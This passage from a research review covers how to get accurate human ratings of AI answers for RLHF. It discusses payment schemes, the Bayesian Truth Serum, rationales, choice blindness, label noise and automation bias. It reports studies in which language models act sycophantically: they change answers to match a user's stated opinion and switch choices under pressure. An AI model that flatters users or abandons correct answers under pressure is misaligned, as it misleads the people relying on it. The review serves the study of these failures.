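So the penalty probably worked because it reduced carelessness. In the investment example, where 60 of 100 raters prefer the answer with the bad arithmetic, a penalty for disagreeing with the majority would fall on the 40 who were right. The requester might not notice the harm, since agreement would rise. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that AI systems that label texts agreed more closely with a majority of human labellers than with individual ones, but it also warns that a majority vote can override a defensible minority reading.

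Raters can agree perfectly by always giving the same answer, a cruder problem that Dasgupta and Ghosh tried to fix. Their method pays two raters for agreeing on an item but subtracts the agreement expected from how often each rater gives each answer. Suppose half of a set of AI answers contain errors. Two raters who always report "no error" agree 100% of the time, but their expected agreement is also 100%, so they earn nothing. Two careful raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of items, and their expected agreement is 50%, so they earn 0.18 per item.

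Their model assumes that a rater who makes no effort does no better than random guessing. But real raters can agree more often than chance without checking any facts. Suppose they compare pairs of answers, and the warmer answer is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Two raters who always choose the warmer one agree every time, while their rates of choosing left and right predict agreement only half the time. They therefore earn 0.50 per pair, more than careful raters do. If warmth is unrelated to truth, a careful rater whose peers all choose by warmth earns nothing on average.

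*Carrot and Stick* (2024) describes a payment scheme for comparing pairs of answers that has the same weakness. A rater who prefers A to B earns more if one other person prefers A to a third answer, C, and less if a different person prefers B to C. This rewards consistent rankings, so it can also reward raters who rank answers by warmth.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, tries to protect people who hold a minority view. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. In the version that Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out, the score for an answer is

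information score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. Suppose 40% of raters say that an AI answer contains an error, and everyone predicted that 25% would. The raters who reported the error score ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. The other 60% score ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, because everyone expected 75% to give their answer. Paying raters simply for agreeing with each other would have favoured the majority.

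A second score rewards accurate predictions, which gives people a reason to predict honestly. In this example, everyone predicted equally badly, so each person loses 0.05. The totals are 0.42 for people who reported the error and −0.28 for everyone else, and they add up to zero across the whole group.

People who answer honestly should score well because they tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A rater who spots an error concludes that errors of this kind are noticeable, and so expects more people to report it than a rater who missed it would. The rater who spotted it therefore expects the group to underestimate how many people notice, which makes reporting the error the best way to try to give a surprisingly common answer.

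Raters who report an error can still lose points on a particular item, because the method rewards a minority answer only if it is more common than people predicted. If 20% report the error when people predicted 25%, those who report it score −0.22. If people predicted 10%, the same 20% score ln(2) = 0.69.

Prelec's method also needs many people to judge each item, which Dasgupta and Ghosh consider too expensive for crowd work. A developer who pays for one label per pair, or even five, has far fewer raters per pair than Prelec's theory assumes. Researchers have designed a version for small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that raters earn the most under it by all giving the same answer.

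Shaw and colleagues gave workers the instruction for the Bayesian Truth Serum but did not use its scoring formula. Their result is therefore evidence that asking people to think about others' answers, with money at stake, can improve accuracy, but not that the formula works. A requester might get the same benefit from a much simpler question.

### Tests with AI feedback

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents the Bayesian Truth Serum and paying raters for agreement as ways to get honest feedback for RLHF. Recent tests of these ideas have mostly used AI models or existing data instead of paid raters. For example, Chen and colleagues tested their method on simulated rankings and a dataset of people's sushi preferences.

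Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian Truth Serum to train a small language model directly. They asked it each true-or-false question 64 times, adding a user's opinion each time, and treated the 64 responses as if each came from a different person. Each response contained an answer and a prediction, and training rewarded high-scoring responses without using the correct answers. When the user stated an opinion, the model changed its answer on 23% of test questions before training and 4% afterwards, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%.

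The result did not carry over well to other models. On the same test, three of the four other small models barely changed, although all five models did better at holding a position through a longer conversation. Training the first model on examples with correct answers reduced its rate further, to 1%, with about one eightieth of the computing, so this method seems better when a requester knows the right answers.

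The comparison between scoring methods is more useful evidence on paying raters for agreement. The small-group version of the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards agreement, did not significantly reduce sycophancy. Peer Truth Serum, which rewards agreement on a rare answer more than on a common one, reduced it by 15 percentage points. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the extra reward for rare answers explains the difference, but they ran each version only once and tested it on 100 questions.

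Unlike 64 human raters, 64 responses from one model share everything the model has learned and cannot meet afterwards to discuss how the scoring works. Human raters might agree always to choose the longer answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peers' answers to score language models, gives guarantees against a single deceptive participant but leaves collusion largely unsolved.

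Raters may care about more than their pay. Someone who wants chatbots to take a certain political line could accept a lower score in exchange for influence over the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes payment schemes as often impractical and instead changes how training combines the labels, so that raters gain less by misreporting their preferences. This addresses raters who try to steer the model, but it gives careless raters no new reason to check answers.

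## Experiments that ask raters for reasons

Payment schemes can reward careful work, but the requester sees only which answer each rater chose. A requester can also ask raters to explain their choices. Raters might then examine the answers more closely, or they might choose as before and write a plausible explanation afterwards. A large experiment found that quoting evidence was associated with much higher accuracy, but its raters judged web pages rather than AI outputs. A smaller experiment used AI answers and found that people will explain choices they never made.

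### Quoting the page

Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, hired workers on Mechanical Turk to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. Workers rated each page as definitely not, probably not, probably or definitely relevant. In one version of the task, the researchers asked only for this rating, and in another they also asked workers to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported it.

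Five workers rated each of 700 pages in each version. The researchers compared these ratings with those of assessors at NIST, the US standards agency, who had sorted the pages into not relevant, relevant and highly relevant. On a two-way scale that merged the top two categories, 54% of the pages were relevant, so a worker who called every page relevant would score 54%.

| Who rated each page | Accuracy, two-way scale | Accuracy, three-way scale |
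|---|---|---|
| One worker, no excerpt | 65% | 47% |
| One worker, with an excerpt | 80% | 64% |
| Majority of five, no excerpts | 84% | 74% |
| Majority of five, with excerpts | 92% | 84% |
| One worker with an excerpt, then one reviewer | 85% | 75% |
| One worker with an excerpt, then four reviewers | 96% | 93% |

A single worker who had to paste an excerpt was more accurate by 15 percentage points on the two-way scale and 17 on the three-way scale. With a majority vote of five workers, the gains were 8 and 10 points, probably because a majority already cancels out some individual carelessness. If the result carried over to AI answers, developers who buy one label per pair would gain the most accuracy.

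The researchers ignored the excerpts when they scored these ratings, so any benefit came from having to provide one. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) suggested two reasons for this in *Why Is That Relevant?*, an earlier report of the same experiment. Finding a believable excerpt for a random answer should take at least as much work as doing the task honestly, and workers may fear getting caught because excerpts are easy to check. This might explain why excerpts seemed to help when, in the experiment by Shaw and colleagues, a notice that answers would be reviewed did not, since workers can ignore a notice but have to enter something when an excerpt is required.

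However, the comparison has a serious weakness. Kutlu and colleagues call it A/B testing, which normally means random assignment, but they do not report assigning workers at random. Both versions paid 5 cents a page, but pasting an excerpt took new workers longer, so anyone who wanted to finish quickly had a reason to prefer the version without excerpts. The researchers acknowledge that some workers may have avoided, abandoned or rushed the version with excerpts.

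The researchers checked whether experience explained the difference, using the 43% of the data they still had. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks were right 63% of the time without excerpts and 78.5% with them. For less experienced workers, the figures were 61.5% and 74.7%. Experience therefore explains little of the difference, but careful and careless workers could still have chosen different versions of the task.

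The time workers took makes the gain harder to explain. Experienced workers ended up spending 29 seconds on a page with an excerpt and 27 seconds without one. Kutlu and colleagues think both versions require the same mental work, which the excerpt merely makes visible. But then it is odd that experienced workers were over 15 points more accurate with excerpts, since the extra two seconds barely cover the copying and pasting. Perhaps having to provide an excerpt made them look for a decisive passage instead of skimming. Or perhaps the better workers were more likely to stay with the excerpt version.

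The small difference in time applies only to the 8% of workers who completed 20 or more tasks, though they did about half the work. In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues asked three trusted annotators to highlight telling phrases in film reviews, which doubled the time they took. Raters comparing two long AI answers might need much more than two extra seconds.

In describing the task, Kutlu and colleagues also don't say whether workers pasted the excerpt before or after choosing a rating. Workers who looked for a passage first could let it decide the rating, while those who rated first might still have changed the rating if they found no passage to support it, or might have defensively bolstered it with any passage they could find.

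### What an excerpt can prove

An excerpt can prove that a page is relevant but not that it is irrelevant, because the useful part might be somewhere else on the page. Workers who rated pages as irrelevant often pasted a passage that summed up the page. Others pasted an error message or Latin filler text, and some wrote "N/A". Kutlu and colleagues could have avoided this by asking for excerpts only from workers who called a page relevant, but they feared that workers would then call pages irrelevant to avoid the extra work.

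Raters who check AI answers for mistakes would have the same difficulty. They can show that an answer contains an error by quoting a false sentence, but no quotation can show that it contains none. If only raters who report errors must quote something, reporting no error becomes the easy choice, and false but pleasant answers get through. Having raters choose between two answers reduces the problem, because a rater who rejects one for an error can quote that error, whichever answer was easier to praise.

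Requiring an excerpt from the page, instead of an explanation in the worker's own words, let a program check that the text came from there. Some workers disliked the restriction and asked for a comment box. Kutlu and colleagues had reason to be wary of such boxes, though. They describe a 2017 image-labelling experiment in which Joseph Chee Chang and colleagues (not the forecasting researchers) found that asking for free-form justifications did not, on its own, make workers more accurate. Drapeau and colleagues (2016) got better results by having workers justify their answer, read an argument for the opposite answer and then reconsider. But this cost so much that spending the same money on more labels gave higher accuracy.

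### Showing the excerpt to a second person

The last two rows of the table come from a third version of the task, in which reviewers saw the page along with the first worker's rating and excerpt. The form attributed these to someone called Tom. Reviewers either agreed with Tom or gave their own rating, and explained why in their own words.

The first worker was right about 78% of the pages. The review corrected 82% of the mistakes and introduced no new ones, which brought accuracy to 96%. Accuracy was 85% with a single reviewer, partly because of a crude rule for settling disagreements. If the worker and the reviewer disagreed, the researchers counted the page as irrelevant, so they discarded the reviewer's correction whenever the worker had missed a relevant page.

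Examples from the pilot study show how an excerpt helped. One worker, Tom, rated a page as definitely irrelevant to a search for dogs to adopt, but pasted in a passage about dogs that needed a new home. The reviewer pointed out that this passage showed why the page was useful. Tom also quoted a list of pigs for adoption from a sanctuary's page, and the reviewer agreed that the sanctuary was an unlikely place to find a dog.

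This result is more encouraging than that of Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, in which people copied wrong answers they could easily have rejected. Reviewers here also knew what someone else had chosen, yet they corrected most of the errors. They had the evidence in front of them, had to explain their decisions and had no obligation to Tom, a stranger they would never meet. A reviewer who works for the same vendor as the rater, or hopes to be rehired by the person who gave the first rating, may be less willing to disagree.

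In the investment example, a rater might choose answer A and quote its statement that the gain cancelled the loss. A reviewer would then know which claim to check and could do the sum in a few seconds. If the rater had quoted only the praise for holding on, the reviewer would at least see that the rater had chosen A for its tone.

### Filtering ratings by their excerpts

Kutlu and colleagues also tried using the excerpts to decide which ratings to keep. A program scored the similarity of each pair of excerpts for a page from 0 to 1. It set a cut-off by rounding the highest score down to the nearest tenth, then kept only ratings whose excerpt was at least that similar to another excerpt. If two workers pasted nearly the same sentence, with a similarity of 0.87, the cut-off would be 0.8. If no other pair reached 0.8, the program would discard the other three ratings.

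This raised the accuracy of a majority of five from 92% to 96%. But in *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) found that filtering lowered majority accuracy from 79.9% to 77.9% on about 5,000 pages from a later NIST collection. When ratings were combined with a method that gives more weight to workers who seem more reliable, filtering lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 74.9%.

The two studies differed in several ways, and the researchers could not say which difference mattered. Workers in the later study saw stored copies of pages instead of live ones, and they rated all the available pages on one topic before starting the next. The filter could plausibly raise or lower accuracy, since it favors workers who notice the same thing. If three raters quote the warm opening of an AI answer and two others quote different lines of its faulty arithmetic, the filter would keep only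 the first three.

The later study also shows that accuracy depends heavily on the pages. For 370 of the new pages, the researchers served topics in random order, as in the original experiment. Workers still had to paste excerpts, but the majority vote of five workers was right only 67.3% of the time, compared with 92% on the original pages. Letting workers stay on one topic raised this to 78.1%. Requiring excerpts therefore doesn't guarantee accurate ratings, and keeping raters on one topic may help about as much. No workers in this study rated pages without excerpts, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the original gain.

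Some of the workers' ratings that were counted as errors were correct. Two of the researchers read the excerpts for 200 pages on which the majority disagreed with NIST, and concluded that NIST's assessors had made a mistake on 21.5% of them. If those pages were typical, NIST's rating was wrong for about 4% of all the pages. The excerpts made it easier to tell these cases from carelessness. A requester could use rationales in the same way to find faulty gold questions, especially ones whose official answer rewards flattery.

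### Explaining a choice one did not make

Raters can also give convincing reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. In 2005, the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the faces before asking them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

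Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick with AI answers. Fifty people each chose the better answer in 20 pairs from data that Bai and colleagues had published. After half of these choices, each person saw a new page with one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and was asked for a reason. Four of those pages showed the answer the person had rejected. The other answer was no longer on the screen, and the one shown was not labeled A or B.

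Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. Wu had AI models compare the written reasons with both answers, then checked the results by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| A reason that fitted the answer they had rejected | 21% |
| A reason that fitted the answer they had chosen | 34.5% |
| A reason too vague to fit either | 35.5% |
| An objection that this was not their choice | 9% |

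One participant chose an answer explaining that Lucifer's name "morning star" comes from the planet Venus. The page then showed the answer they had rejected, which claimed that Lucifer was a planet and the brightest thing in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this claim as specific and accurate.

But such cases made up only about a fifth of the swaps. People more often gave a reason that fitted their original choice, perhaps because they wrote from memory without rereading the page. Others may have noticed something wrong and kept quiet. Two fifths of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine of them described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, though they had not objected to any of the swaps. All 18 objections came from 11 people, so the true rate is also less certain than one might expect from 200 trials.

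The participants may not have had a strong preference between the answers, and somebody who nearly picked the other answer has little reason to be surprised by it. The participants' choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Wu changed what people saw only after they had chosen, when a real rating platform would already have recorded the choice correctly, so the experiment does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong. To find out whether the choices were unstable, a researcher would have to show people the same pairs again. The experiment also doesn't test whether writing reasons changes the first choice, because everybody chose before giving a reason and there was no group that never had to give one.

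It does undermine the use of explanations as evidence of how raters decided. A reviewer who asks a rater to justify a label could get a fluent answer even if the rater had clicked the wrong button. This is a problem for process accountability, because raters can be rewarded for a good method only if their explanations describe the method they used. Keeping both answers on the screen would probably help raters notice such mistakes. Wu notes that many professional platforms already do this, so their raters may be harder to fool.

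AI models that act as raters have a related weakness. Wu had fifteen models choose between answers and give reasons, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. When Wu had the models first state their choice without reasons, four of them accepted the claim much more often, with DeepSeek-R1's rate rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. For these models, the written reasons seem to have provided a record to check.

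But the record did little to stop models from switching under pressure. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but added that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median switching rate was 91.4% among the thirteen models with usable results.

### How much label error a reward model can hide

Wu also tested what would happen if many labels really were wrong, by flipping some of the labels in Bai and colleagues' dataset of about 160,000 training pairs. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, then tested them on pairs with unaltered labels.

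The models still usually ranked the answers in the same order, but with smaller differences between their scores. This follows from the formula for reward models. If 80% of raters prefer answer B to answer A, the best-fitting scores put B ahead by ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. If 30% of the labels then flip at random, B wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the comparisons, and its lead shrinks to ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49. B is still ahead, so a test that checks only which answer scores higher gives the same result.

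In the experiment, flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's average lead, and flipping 32.6% halved the larger model's. Yet the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped, and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped. A developer who watches only accuracy could easily miss this many labeling errors.

A developer can make up for a smaller lead by rescaling the scores, but the weaker signal may still get lost among the model's other mistakes. To test this, Wu had a chatbot write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and let the altered reward models choose the best ones. A reward model trained on unaltered labels then graded the choices. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the choices improved on random ones. With half the labels flipped, the choices were no better than random ones, as expected, because such labels contain no information.

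The altered reward models still gave their top-ranked answers higher scores as the number of answers grew. This would happen with any scores, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two, but a developer might mistake the rise for progress.

Errors on close pairs did the most damage. Flipping the 30% of labels where the reward model saw the smallest difference nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest difference left most of it intact. This is surprising, because a single wrong label shifts the scores more on an easy pair. Perhaps a model can still learn obvious differences from the remaining pairs, but not subtle ones. If so, rationales would be most valuable on close pairs, where raters are also most likely to make mistakes.

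Random flips resemble carelessness more than a shared taste for flattery, which would lead most raters to choose the wrong answer. But random noise can also bias a model. The correlation between the smaller model's scores and length rose as Wu flipped more labels, from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30%. A model that cannot learn from the labels which answer is right may rely instead on features that are easy to detect.

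### Reasons before a choice

Asking for reasons before a choice, to avoid ones that may be invented afterwards, can backfire. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste different brands of strawberry jam. Students who analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with experts' ratings than students who did not. JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making* describes the preferences of students who did not analyse their reasons as very similar to the experts'.

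In another experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others rated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong features, and that rating many features makes the options seem more alike. Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students had a similar problem when they let an irrelevant detail, that Robert plays tennis, influence their judgments.

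How far this applies to AI answers depends on how good a rater's first reaction is. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) assume that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences, which analysis can spoil. That assumption seems fair for jam, but a rater's first reaction to a flattering answer may be the mistake the requester wants to prevent, in which case analysis could help by disrupting it. Analysis could also make things worse if the rater correctly senses that something is wrong with A but can't put it into words, and so gives A credit for its friendly tone.

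Existing datasets don't settle the matter. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected written justifications for 7,118 pairs of AI answers. They believe theirs was the first open dataset of its kind to cover general subjects. Raters first scored both answers on five qualities, including correctness and verbosity, then chose the better answer and justified the choice in their own words. The guidelines told raters to look things up online if unsure, and to favour an answer that challenged a false assumption in the question, which would mean choosing B in the investment example.

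Scoring every quality first is close to what Wilson and Schooler's students did with the courses, so it might have made the answers seem more alike. Raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness score, which is some evidence that they could tell the answers apart. But every rater both scored the answers and wrote a justification, so the dataset cannot show whether either step improved the choices.

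Training on the justifications also did not make a model more accurate. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to write a justification and then name the better answer was right 88.1% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while the same kind of model trained only to name the better answer was right 90.0% of the time. They caution that the dataset was small and that more structured explanations might work better.

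Developers can also waste raters' reasons when they clean their data. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and removed pairs on which even those three differed widely. This raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.843, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But suppose four raters mildly prefer the flattering answer and a fifth strongly prefers the other one after finding a false claim in the flattering one. The method would drop the fifth rating without anyone considering the reason for it. A requester could instead have someone read dissenters' justifications before discarding their ratings.

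### When a reason is likely to help

The experiments differ in what raters had to provide and when they had to provide it.

| Experiment | What people had to provide | When | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutlu and colleagues, web pages | A passage from the page | Order not reported | 15 points higher for one worker |
| Joseph Chee Chang and colleagues, images | An explanation in their own words | After labelling, if they disagreed with others | No gain from the explanation alone |
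| Wilson and Schooler, jams | An analysis of their own feelings | Before stating a preference | Less agreement with experts |
| Wu, AI answers | An explanation in their own words | After choosing | Not measured |

Only the workers who had to quote a passage were more accurate. They had to go back to the page to find one, whereas people can explain their feelings without looking at anything again. But the tasks also differed, because a web page contains evidence of whether it is relevant and a jar of jam has nothing to quote. The benefit might come from having to quote, or from answering a question that people can settle by looking. None of these experiments varied one without the other.

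It is even less clear when raters should be asked for reasons. Writing down their thoughts first seemed to help Tetlock and colleagues' accountable participants, but the jam experiment suggests that thinking first is risky when people can give any reason they like. Asking for checkable evidence before the choice therefore seems the best option, though this is inferred from experiments on quite different tasks. Evidence given after the choice can still help a reviewer find mistakes, as it did with the page about dogs.

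Quotations are also less useful for judging many AI answers than for judging web pages. A rater can show that a page discusses adopting dogs by quoting it, but quoting a chatbot's answer shows only that the chatbot wrote those words. A rater who likes answer A can quote its praise for the user as easily as its arithmetic. To test a factual claim, a rater needs evidence from outside the answer, such as a passage from a reliable source. In the investment example, the form could ask the rater to work out how much of the original $100 is left after each step. The rater would then have written down $50 and $75 before choosing between an answer that gives the right total and one that says the money is all back.

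## Experiments with people judging AI outputs and AI advice

Searches of the research literature found no trial that randomly assigned raters of AI outputs to be either accountable or named, or anonymous, and then compared the accuracy of their labels. Liu and colleagues' test of gold questions and Wu's test of whether people notice swapped answers both used raters of AI outputs, but neither had an unaccountable comparison group.

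Researchers have tested how accountability affects people deciding whether to accept advice from an AI system or an older automated aid. This task is close to rating because it also requires judging whether a machine is right. People who label data also increasingly do so with help from AI, as Almog (2026) notes in *Barriers to AI Adoption*. That help might be a suggested label or an AI-written critique listing the faults of each answer.

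### Trusting a faulty aid

People who have an automated aid may stop looking for information themselves, a habit researchers call automation bias. It leads to two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report for NASA. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or even though other information contradicts it.

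A rater makes an omission error when they miss a false claim that the AI critique also leaves out. A rater makes a commission error when they mark an answer down for a claim that the critique lists as a mistake, even though a reliable source on the screen shows that the claim is true.

Both errors were common when Skitka had 80 students operate a simple flight simulator. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. These students knew the aid sometimes failed and their gauges were always right. The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave a wrong instruction for six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

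Doubting the aid did not protect these students from its errors. On average, they thought its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. But they still handled more events correctly overall than students without an aid, 89 compared with 84. A requester who introduces AI critiques could likewise see average accuracy improve and not notice that raters have stopped catching the errors the critiques miss.

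Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces these errors. Students again monitored a simulated flight with an automated aid. Some were held accountable for their accuracy, some for their overall performance and some for their speed, while others were not held accountable. Students accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds and checked the aid against other information more often, without taking longer to respond. Accountability for speed did not help in the same way, so a rater whose manager asks only about pairs rated per hour probably won't check an AI critique more carefully.

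Shah and Bliss (2017) found a similar benefit in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*. In their experiment, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but only if they were not held accountable.

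The result did not hold for professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), told some experienced airline pilots that researchers would monitor how they used a simulator's automated systems and interview them about it afterwards. For the other pilots, they pointed the camera away and said the data-collection computer had broken down. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly.

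However, pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer omission errors, whichever group they were in. This finding came only from a later analysis and doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Pilots also answer for their flying throughout their careers, so a broken computer may not have made any of them feel unaccountable. Experienced raters who have worked under gold questions for years might likewise react little to one more notice.

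*Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, comes closer to office work. In it, 93 people, mostly psychology students, chose the best five of ten job applicants with the help of a dashboard that scored each one. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. The researchers told one group that European data protection law made them responsible for checking the dashboard's assessments, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. They warned another group that similar systems make errors, and gave a third only basic instructions.

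| Instruction | Detailed pages opened, first task | Correct applicants out of five, first task | Correct applicants out of five, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Responsibility and questions afterwards | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The responsible group did not check significantly more than the group with basic instructions and chose no better. The warning made people check more, and they thought they had chosen better, but their choices were not significantly better either. Everyone scored above four out of five, which left little room to improve. Across all groups, people who opened more pages chose better applicants.

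The responsible group reported feeling more responsible, but they may simply have recognised the wording of the question. Participants had to say whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the data protection law, and only this group had read about that law.

### Using AI advice while somebody watches

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) examines the rejection of good advice, whereas the main danger in the experiments above was accepting bad advice. Each of the 220 participants sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as cat or truck. If an AI system's answer differed from theirs, they could switch to it. Participants were right 47% of the time on their own, and they knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

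All participants had to join a short video call with the researcher afterwards to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus. The bonus depended only on whether one randomly chosen answer was correct. Half of the participants also expected the researcher to review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. Nobody had to justify anything, and the review could not affect their pay.

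The participants who expected this review used the AI's advice less and were less accurate. Almog then found much the same thing in a real job. The 450 freelancers, hired through the online marketplace Upwork, had experience with data annotation and also sorted images with AI advice. They knew that an HR specialist would evaluate them and that the firm would invite 30% of them back at double the pay. In one group, the specialist would see only each worker's final accuracy. For the others, the specialist would also see how often the worker had changed an answer after seeing the AI's.

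| Experiment | What the observer would see | Answers switched to the AI's | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video call | Whether the person won the bonus | 44.0% | 80.9% |
| Video call | The same, and use of AI | 39.5% | 78.2% |
| Upwork job | Accuracy | 30.5% | 79.1% |
| Upwork job | Accuracy and use of AI | 26.2% | 76.4% |

People showed little tendency to reject the worst advice first. In the video-call experiment, the AI disagreed with participants on about 55% of images. Across all images, it was right 38 percentage points more often than they were, so rejecting its answer in a typical disagreement would lose 38/55, or about 0.69, of a correct answer. Rejecting 4.5 points' worth of advice at random would therefore lower accuracy by about 3.1 points, which is close to the actual loss of 2.7.

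Upwork workers whose use of AI was visible spent two seconds longer on their first choice, but that choice was no more accurate.

Almog also looked for the reason. After the job, workers chose which of their traits the firm would praise in public feedback on their profiles. The share who chose confidence in their own judgment more than doubled when the feedback would also show how much they had used AI. They apparently feared that accepting advice would make them look unsure of themselves. Workers on the video call had no job at stake, yet 42 of the 110 who expected a review of their AI use said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of the other 110.

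Some people may react to this pressure much more than others. In the video-call experiment, participants from ethnic minorities reduced their use of AI by 9.6 percentage points more than white participants, who showed no clear reaction. This was an exploratory analysis of a fairly small sample. If the difference is real, a requester who displays raters' use of AI could make some groups look less competent than they are.

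Hiding names would not have solved the problem. The HR specialist reviewed anonymised profiles, and workers still changed their behaviour because whether they would get more work depended on the profile. On the video call, participants appeared under their platform IDs, but the researcher could see their faces.

The Upwork experiment shows what happened when the evaluator could see part of the annotators' method. It doesn't show that accountability in general makes annotators less accurate, because both groups were accountable for their accuracy. The result fits the forecasting tournament, where people accountable only for accuracy did at least as well as those also accountable for their method.

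### Following advice that is plainly wrong

People can also feel pressure to agree with the AI, even if nobody is watching. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) adapted research on social conformity by replacing the other people with an algorithm. In four studies, 1,445 crowd workers classified simple images that people could classify perfectly without help. Many still followed the algorithm's advice when it was clearly wrong.

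*Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (2023), an earlier report on three of these studies, put the conformity rate at 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. Workers were more likely to follow wrong advice from an algorithm than identical advice from a human. Zalmanson's research group, AIM Lab (2026), counts people instead of tasks in its summary of all four studies, and reports that 19% to 26.5% of participants conformed.

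Liel and Zalmanson found that people conformed to the AI partly because they felt uncomfortable disagreeing with it. People may also follow an AI because they trust it more than their own eyes or want to save effort. The discomfort resembles the normative influence that Deutsch and Gerard distinguished from informational influence, although an AI, unlike a person, can't be disappointed when someone disagrees. Liel and Zalmanson think the pressure comes from the standing of algorithms in workplaces and society. Crowd workers might also reasonably assume that a requester who supplies AI advice wants them to use it.

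Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions would have a large effect on real life. A requester could easily tell raters this, but it isn't accountability, and it could make them overconfident, as Tetlock and colleagues noted.

### What people expect the observer to value

Accountability led students in the flight simulator to check their aid, while Almog's participants turned down good advice. The two groups may have behaved differently because they expected the observer to value different things. Students who were accountable for accuracy could please the observer only by responding correctly, so they had reason to check the gauges. People whose use of AI is observed may want to seem capable of thinking for themselves, and they can do that by rejecting advice whether or not it is good.

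Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers who must report a decision consider how much the people they answer to will value an algorithm's advice.

People may sometimes expect an observer to favour the machine. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) had 40 people play a resource-management game with an AI partner. Those who expected an interview about their decisions shared more with the partner, which raised the partner's score and lowered their own. They may have assumed that the interviewer wanted to see cooperation.

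The Upwork experiment shows that requesters cannot settle workers' expectations about how they will be judged just by announcing what they want. Workers knew that the HR specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they would be in another session with the same AI. They still followed the AI's advice less when the specialist could see how often they followed it. Telling them that the specialist knew about their strong record on the platform made no difference.

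Their fear had some basis. The workers Almog rehired to rate other workers' profiles penalised three extra uses of AI advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on picking somebody accurate. But accuracy fell by 2.7 points when switching fell by 4.3, which means nearly two fewer correct answers for every three rejected suggestions. If the specialist judged profiles as these workers did, rejecting advice to make a good impression would have lowered a worker's rating overall.

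The tasks also differed in whether people could check the advice, which could explain the results without any reference to the observer. Students in the simulator had gauges that were always right, so a worried student could find out whether the aid had failed. People judging blurred photographs had nothing else to check, and Almog chose that task because extra effort would help little. Accountability may therefore have improved accuracy only where people could verify the advice. No experiment has varied both the observer's values and the chance to check, so their effects remain hard to separate.

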